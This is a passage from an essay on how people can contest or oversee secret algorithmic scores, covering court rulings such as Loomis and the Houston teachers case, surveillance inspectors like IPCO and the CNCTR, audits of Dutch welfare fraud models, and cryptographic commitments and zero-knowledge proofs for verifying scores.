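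Companies still dispute whether their scores are decisions. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court summarised a lower court's view that this depends on whether the score was decisive for the customer's treatment, not on whether a contract followed (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026).

These outcomes punish companies that say nothing useful, but they offer less help to someone who has received a clear, plausible explanation that may be false. The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, and White & Case reported in summer 2026 that those amendments were still under negotiation.

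### Secret scores in American courts

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15(1)(h), though a lender that refuses a loan because of a credit score must tell the applicant the score and the main factors that hurt it. People contesting government decisions rely on the constitutional right to due process. Judges applied that right differently to secret scores in two rulings a year apart.

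Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report from COMPAS, software that estimates the risk of reoffending, and it rated him high-risk. He got six years in prison and five of supervision. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how the software weighted his answers. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the facts in the report, which came from public records and his own answers, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

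The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and from treating it as the determining factor. Reports must warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin. They must also warn that some studies suggested the tool overrated the risk from minority offenders, and that its makers had designed it for decisions after sentencing.

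A warning of this kind is a weak substitute for a challenge. A judge who reads it knows to be sceptical but not how sceptical to be, and Loomis couldn't supply the missing evidence. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem, and that the court had refused the company's request to file a brief.

Teachers in Houston did better when they challenged secret scores. Their school district used SAS software to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and considered the scores when deciding whom to fire. SAS kept its equations and code secret, and the district didn't check the results. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due-process claim proceed, accepting that they had no meaningful way to ensure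 their scores were correct. A data-entry mistake or a bug could lead to a teacher being fired, and because each score depended on the others, the district could not correct one score without affecting others.

Loomis could at least check the inputs, and his judge had other grounds for the sentence. The teachers' scores could decide their cases, and nobody outside SAS could reproduce them. The judge in the teachers' case still did not think they were entitled to the trade secret. If a public body's use of a secret algorithm for serious decisions violates due process, the judge reasoned, the remedy is to stop the policy and leave the company its secret. The district settled later that year, agreeing not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently verify. The result resembles the French rule that an authority may not fully automate a decision it can't explain. With this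 remedy, the court doesn't have to inspect the algorithm, but it only works if the state can manage without the tool.

### Who argues for the excluded person

The inspection that the CJEU requires resembles the secret part of a closed material procedure, in which special advocates see the state's evidence. But the inspection gives the excluded person fewer safeguards, even though revealing a company's secret is usually less dangerous than revealing an informer's name. EU law has a third model, for lawsuits over stolen trade secrets.

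| | Closed material procedure | Inspection under *Dun & Bradstreet* | EU lawsuit over a stolen trade secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the secret | Judge, state, special advocates | Company, and the regulator or court | Judge, and at least one person from each side with their lawyers |
| Who argues for the excluded person | A special advocate | Nobody, unless national law provides someone | Their own lawyer, who is not excluded |
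| Minimum disclosure | A gist, if the stakes are high enough | Some explanation, as far as the balance allows | The secret itself, to that one person and their lawyers |
| What the secret hearing decides | The whole case | How much to disclose | The whole case |

A business accused of stealing Dun & Bradstreet's formula would therefore have the right to a representative at the closed hearing, while CK, whom the formula harmed, has no such guarantee. The Vienna court pointed to the rules for stolen secrets when it referred the case, but the CJEU did not extend their protection to her. The ruling does not stop a national court from doing so, for example by showing the formula to her lawyer and an expert who promise to keep it confidential. This would be much easier to arrange than in a terrorism case, since the lawyer would need no security clearance and would pose little commercial risk.

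In a closed hearing, the judge decides whether the state acted lawfully and gives an OPEN judgment, which may say little. After an inspection, CK learns only what the regulator or court lets her see, and she still has to go back to the company, argue that the refusal was wrong and perhaps sue a third time. The ruling in her case doesn't specify what she must be told about the material the court held back or its reasons for holding it back.

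The CJEU addressed this question for police files in a 2023 case. A Belgian man who had been denied a security clearance asked a regulator to check his police data, and it told him only that it had made the necessary checks. The CJEU held that he must be able to challenge the regulator in court, and that the judge must be able to examine the regulator's reasons and evidence even if the man can't see them. BEUC reads the case as meaning that people need enough information to decide whether suing is worthwhile. The same reasoning should apply to a credit applicant who is told only that a regulator has inspected the formula and found the explanation accurate.

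The Vienna court had one advantage over a British judge in a closed hearing. It appointed an expert who understood the model and could specify which data, values and comparison scores would show whether the company's explanation was true. Special advocates, the lawyers who represent claimants' interests in British closed hearings, have rarely managed to call an expert and may not understand the model themselves. But CK had no guarantee that a lawyer would see the results.

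## Inspection, audit and proof that do not depend on the affected person

The Vienna court's expert examined Dun & Bradstreet's scoring only because CK had sued. A traveller who doesn't know about the mark on her record has no reason to sue, so someone else has to start any check on her case. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to track how many people challenge an automated system, because a high rate may point to a flaw. But a secret system attracts few challenges however bad it is, and its managers may take the low number as a sign that it works well.

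### Inspectors who can open the files

In Britain the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the former judge Sir Brian Leveson, oversees the use of covert powers by about 600 public bodies. Judges in his office, IPCO, approve the most intrusive warrants before agencies use them. IPCO's *Carrying out an inspection* explains that its inspectors afterwards read the original application, the approval and any renewals, and interview staff. They also check files for the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (IPT) when it asks.

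IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records 393 inspections in 2024. The judges refused 13 applications, including one of the 3,059 for interception warrants, and asked for more information in another 93 cases.

Under section 231 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Commissioner must sometimes tell a person that an agency broke the rules in their case. The mistake must have caused them significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of their human rights is not enough by itself. Telling them must also be in the public interest, which the Commissioner weighs against any risk to national security. Mistakes by phone companies don't count. The Commissioner also tells the person that they can apply to the IPT, as IPCO noted in its report for 2018.

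Few people are told that a serious error has affected them. In 2017 inspectors found 24 serious errors, but the Commissioner notified only eight people that year, and Bingham Centre's *serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers* objected that some victims would apparently never find out. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* describes 11 investigations, two of which, into the seizure of migrants' phones and a wrongful arrest, led to a decision to inform those affected. In 2024 there were nine investigations, and nobody was informed. In all nine, police trying to reach somebody in danger had gone to the wrong address because of an administrative mistake, and the Commissioner decided that the residents had not suffered significant harm. EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) reports that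 four errors met the definition of a serious error in 2025.

The number of lesser errors is much larger, but it depends partly on how thoroughly an agency checks. The intelligence agencies reported 333 in 2024, up from 222. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets (large collections of data mostly about people of no interest to it) rose from 43 to 113 after it tightened its audits of staff's stated reasons for searching them. Most were typing mistakes. When MI5 found that it had left a covert camera accessible after the camera's authorisation ended, it reviewed its other cameras and found ten more cases.

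Nadia's problem would probably not count as an error. If every official followed the rules and the model matched her to a number that had changed owners, nobody broke a requirement that the Commissioner enforces. The border agency's use of ordinary booking data would also normally fall outside his remit.

An affected person who asks the inspectors may get the same answer the agencies give. In November 2023 a Mr Horsfall asked the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the agencies and has a duty to tell victims about errors, whether anyone had reported errors in the disclosure to police of calls between him and his lawyers. IPCO would neither confirm nor deny it. The Information Commissioner found that IPCO had met its data protection obligations, and a judge refused Horsfall permission to sue.

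### When agencies mislead the inspectors

An inspector depends on what the agency has written down and is willing to hand over. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. The government released them in September 2024, after the Commissioner challenged the refusal.

MI5's false account in Beth's case was harder to catch because the inspectors didn't know anything was missing. IPCO had inspected MI5's handling of the informer X in 2022, found significant failings and demanded immediate changes. But its inspectors had no independent way to learn what an officer had told a journalist by telephone, and they accepted MI5's assurances about that. Leveson said failures of candour "undermine the entire basis of oversight".

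Sometimes the agency itself doesn't know where its data is. The Commissioner's report for 2025 disclosed that GCHQ could not account for thousands of memory sticks, discs and other storage devices, some of which may hold data obtained under surveillance powers. Martin (2026) notes in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that inspectors had raised the underlying problems several years earlier. Their persistence eventually made the matter public but had not led to an inventory.

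### What IPCO asks about AI

In March 2025 IPCO (2025) published a statement of its interest in AI. IPCO's main concerns are whether AI lets agencies investigate more people, and whether it changes how far they intrude on those people and on bystanders. The statement covers tools that help officials apply for a power, carry out surveillance, analyse the results or decide what to delete, including AI features in ordinary office software. Inspectors now use the statement to identify which systems to ask about. IPCO's report for 2024 describes this approach, but its technology chapter names no tool that inspectors had examined.

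Many of the questions that inspections raise are technical. Members of the Technology Advisory Panel of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) joined inspections at MI5, MI6, GCHQ, the National Crime Agency and two police forces in 2024. In 2025 the panel published IPCO's *AI Assessment Framework*, a set of questions about a model's concept, development, operation and results, meant to establish whether the model is the right tool for the task. IPCO stresses that the questions are not its policy, and the panel's advice cannot bind the judges who approve warrants.

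The panel has six members, according to Computer Weekly. The government cut IPCO's budget by about 4 per cent for 2025–26, to £15.31 million, and IPCO warned that further cuts could make inspections less frequent or less thorough. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that the agencies are probably using AI for tasks such as translation, summaries and profiling, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps in the rules for such use.

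### French and Dutch regulators

Since 2015, French law has allowed the intelligence services to run algorithms over connection data held by phone and internet companies to detect terrorist threats. A commission called the CNCTR gives its opinion on each algorithm and its detection settings in advance. It then has permanent, complete and direct access to the algorithm and the data, and the services must tell it about any change. The first authorisation lasts two months. If the algorithm flags someone, the services need a further authorisation to identify them.

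The commission cannot forbid surveillance by itself, but since 2021, if the Prime Minister approves surveillance against its advice, France's highest administrative court must rule within 24 hours. Except in emergencies, the services must wait for the ruling. In June 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down an extension of algorithmic surveillance to organised crime because the algorithms would have processed full web addresses, which can reveal what somebody was reading.

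Nadia would learn nothing from the French system, but it would make a border agency describe its model to outsiders before using it, when a question such as "how old can a phone match be?" is easiest to answer.

In the Netherlands, the oversight committee CTIVD can make binding decisions on complaints. In 2022, after a complaint by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, it ordered the intelligence services to delete five bulk datasets they had kept too long. The complaint protected everyone in those datasets. Most people in such datasets are of no interest to the services and would never have known to complain.

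### Deeks's proposals for the United States

*Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's extract from Ashley Deeks's 2025 book on the "double black box", argues that AI makes oversight harder for lawyers inside agencies, who often provide the main legal check on secret operations. A lawyer can ask a colleague why he chose a target, but it is harder to learn which factors an algorithm used. It is harder still to find out what data a contractor used to train it, and some of that data may have needed a warrant that nobody obtained. Power then moves to engineers, who set priorities when they decide which outcomes a model should favour.

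Deeks points out that intelligence officials wrongly described to America's surveillance court how National Security Agency tools worked, even before neural networks were involved. She also cites a commission on AI whose staff interviewed many officials who freely admitted they didn't understand basic AI concepts.

In Just Security, Deeks proposes changes for both branches of government:

- Congress could pass a framework law for high-risk AI in national security, modelled on the covert action statute, which requires the president to approve operations in writing and report them to the intelligence committees.
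- If it can't agree on that, it should at least require regular reports on how agencies use AI, as it does for offensive cyber operations.
- A joint congressional committee on AI, with permanent staff, could give legislators their own technical advice.
- Agency lawyers should advise before anyone builds a system, on whether to use machine learning at all and which data to exclude.
- Several departments should review high-risk tools together, as they did for targeted killings under President Obama.

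The early legal advice would probably help someone like Nadia most, because it could change the model before it scored anyone. A report to Congress would more likely describe the programme than address the reliability of old phone numbers. Deeks doesn't propose specific changes for inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of American agencies. Their independence is uncertain because President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

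### Two Dutch welfare models

Outside auditors can examine a system's results without waiting for an official inspector. In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published an analysis of a model that Rotterdam had used to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The reporters had asked many European cities about such systems, and Rotterdam released the code and, when faced with possible legal action under freedom-of-information law, the model itself. The reporters also obtained the training data from 12,707 past investigations.

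With the model on their own computers, the reporters could change one fact about an invented person and see how that affected the score. The model combined 315 inputs, including caseworkers' subjective opinions, through 500 decision trees. The reporters found that it discriminated by sex, age, parenthood and ethnicity. It could discriminate by ethnicity without having it as an input because it had information about how well people spoke Dutch.

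The audit needed no complainant, but it came too late to help anyone the model had selected for investigation. Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021, after the city's own audit office criticised it.

Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, used 15 facts about each welfare application and left out sex, nationality and postcode. The developers chose a type of model that people can read, and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city released several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. In 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw published an investigation based on this material.

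The first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers gave some training cases more weight than others, and the difference largely disappeared in their tests. In a live pilot in 2023 on roughly 1,600 applications, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also little better than caseworkers at picking applications that needed checking, and the city abandoned it.

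Amsterdam's experience shows that a model can pass a careful test on past cases and still treat new applicants unfairly. Any approval given before a system goes live, including the French kind, therefore gives less assurance that the system will be fair in use.

### Auditing a system that stays secret

Neither city insisted on complete secrecy. If the border agency did, an auditor with security clearance would have to work inside the agency and would need:

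- the exact version of the model that officials used, and a way to run it on altered records;
- a random sample of flagged travellers, and of travellers the model did not flag;
- someone other than the officials who made the decisions to establish the truth about each;
- information such as nationality and sex, even if the model doesn't use it, to compare groups;
- permission to publish the error rates without the agency's approval.

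The sample can be small. Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the agency's 1,090 flags. About 25 would be right, so the auditor could estimate that between about 5 and 11 per cent of all flags are right. If 200 of the 1,090 came from old phone matches, about 55 of those would appear in the sample, and all of them would be wrong. If phone matches were as reliable as other flags, that would happen by chance only about once in 100 times, so the auditor should go on to check all 200, which would clear Nadia without anyone having heard from her.

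Missed targets are much harder to count. The model misses ten real targets among nearly a million unflagged travellers, and nine times out of ten, a random sample of 10,000 of those travellers would include none of the missed targets. The agency would then have to rely on other evidence, such as later arrests.

The third requirement is the hardest to meet. A welfare investigator can compare a bank statement with an application form, but the only evidence about a suspected smuggler may be that officers questioned her and found nothing. Reviewers may also judge a traveller more harshly if they know she has a high score, so they shouldn't see the score.

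### Fixing the rule in advance

Cryptography allows a check without anyone outside the agency seeing the model. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains how an authority could show "procedural regularity", meaning that it used the same rule for everyone and fixed that rule before it knew whose case would come up.

The simpler tool is a commitment, a sealed record that the agency can't alter later. For the border agency it would work like this:

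1. The agency writes its model and its threshold of 80 into a file and adds a long random number.
2. A standard program called a hash function turns the file into a fingerprint of 64 characters, which the agency publishes on 1 January.
3. In June the model flags Nadia, and the agency seals a copy of her data in the same way.
4. If a judge later asks for the rule, the agency hands over the file, and the judge runs the same program on it. If anyone has changed the 80 to 70, the fingerprints will be completely different.

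The random number stops outsiders from guessing the threshold. Without it, someone who knew the rest of the file could try every value from 0 to 100 and see which one produced the published fingerprint.

A commitment takes very little effort, and it addresses the problem of reasons given late. An agency that sealed its grounds on the day of its decision couldn't replace them once a lawsuit began. Commitments can also work for systems whose existence is secret. Publishing a fingerprint would normally reveal that a system exists, but every agency could publish one each month for a folder that may be empty, since the fingerprint of an empty folder with a random number added looks like any other.

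### Proving a score without showing the model

Opening the file reveals the rule to the judge. A zero-knowledge proof lets the agency show, without opening the file to anyone, that it followed the sealed rule. The agency proves that running the model with one specified fingerprint on the data with another gives 87.

The agency breaks the calculation into many small additions and multiplications and seals every intermediate result. The checker, or a hash function in its place, then picks a random number that combines the steps into a few equations. If the agency cheated on even one step, the equations would almost certainly fail, because it couldn't know the random number when it sealed its results. In a typical system, the chance that cheating goes undetected is far below one in a trillion. The agency also adds random values so that the equations reveal nothing about the model.

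These proofs used to be impractically slow for machine learning. In 2021 Liu, Xie and Zhang took 88 seconds to prove one result from an image-recognition network with 15 million parameters (the numbers a model learns). By 2025 *zkPyTorch*, a system for producing such proofs, took 2.2 seconds for a network of the same design. Checking a proof is usually much faster than producing one.

Risk models are often smaller than that network. At two seconds each, proofs for a million travellers would take one processor about 23 days, or 24 processors about a day. Proofs for language models take much longer. *zkPyTorch* needed 150 seconds per token (roughly a word or part of a word) for a model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, a 300-token summary of an asylum interview would take over 12 hours to prove, though the model could write it in seconds. Sun, Li and Zhang had reported in 2024 that graphics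 processors could prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes.

Developers also have to replace a model's decimals with whole numbers before they can produce a proof. The proved version may therefore differ slightly from the one officials used, which matters for someone whose score is close to a cutoff, such as 80.1 when the cutoff is 80.

### What a proof leaves out

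The proof shows that the agency applied the sealed rule to the sealed data. Nadia's proof would be valid, because the model gives 87 to someone with her trips and that phone number.

A proof that an agency followed its rule would not show that the rule was any good. In 2011 the US government ran its annual visa lottery with a faulty program that chose about 90 per cent of the winners from people who had applied in the first two days. It had to cancel the result after telling about 22,000 people that they had won. Kroll and colleagues use the lottery as an example of a process that could be made verifiable. But a proof that the government had run the faulty program exactly as written would also have been valid, so someone would still have had to look at the winners to notice the fault.

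Researchers have begun to prove more useful claims. In 2020 Zhang, Fang and colleagues proved the accuracy of a secret decision tree on 5,000 test cases in about four minutes. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets an auditor query a sealed model and get proved answers, including what would have happened if an input had been different. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) showed how to prove that a company computed an explanation by a fixed method, which would stop a bank from adjusting the explanation in its own favour. All these methods still depend on the company or agency sealing the right data and on an outsider asking a good question.

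| What went wrong | Inspector | Results audit | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency used a different rule for one traveller | Finds it if the records are honest | Unlikely to find it | Exposes it |
| The rule breaks the law | Can find it | Finds some cases, such as discrimination | Exposes it only if someone has specified the legal limit as a calculation |
| Old phone matches are usually wrong | Finds it by testing results | Finds it | Doesn't expose it without reliable outcomes |
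| The official approved the score without reading the file | Finds it from notes and timings | Can suggest it | Doesn't expose it |
| Nadia got her number after the investigation | Finds it only by obtaining the date | Shows a pattern that may lead to her case | Doesn't expose it |

For intelligence agencies, the proofs add less than the commitments do, because an inspector with clearance can rerun the model and a sealed record guarantees that it is the right version. The proofs are more useful in disputes with companies such as Dun & Bradstreet, which could use them to satisfy a customer's lawyer without revealing the formula.

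A proof that a score was calculated correctly also can't show that the agency had no second model, or that an officer didn't mark a record for reasons of his own. Someone who knows the decision can at least compare it with the proved score, but Nadia can't while her record stays secret. If the agency sent every traveller a sealed score with a proof, she would know only that her unknown score was correctly calculated.

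### Contestation or only oversight

These checks can correct errors, but they don't let Nadia contest the decision, because she doesn't start the process, see its evidence or receive its result.

An inspection can lead to a challenge when the inspector tells the victim, as section 231 allows. Parliament could set a lower threshold for AI by requiring an agency to notify anyone it had wrongly flagged and acted against, unless the notice would expose an investigation. Notifying Nadia would carry little risk of exposing one, because an inspector would already have established that she had nothing to do with smuggling. The agency could still object that the letter would reveal how it chooses people, but the letter needn't name the phone number.

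People could also have a say earlier. Landau and colleagues want the people a system affects, or their advocates, to be involved from the first discussions of it. An agency that can't consult travellers about a secret model could consult a few lawyers with security clearance who have represented travellers. These lawyers might well ask, for example, what happens when a phone number is reassigned to someone else.

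Like the tribunal, the inspector could ask Nadia for a dated list of her phone numbers without revealing why. Suppose IPCO had authority over the border agency and wrote to request such a list from all 200 people flagged through old phone matches and from 19,800 other travellers chosen at random. Only about one in 100 recipients would be flagged. Some people would ignore the letter, and a real smuggler might lie, so the inspector would have to check the dates with phone companies. Nadia's reply would still give the inspector a reason to remove the mark, although she would not know she had contested anything.
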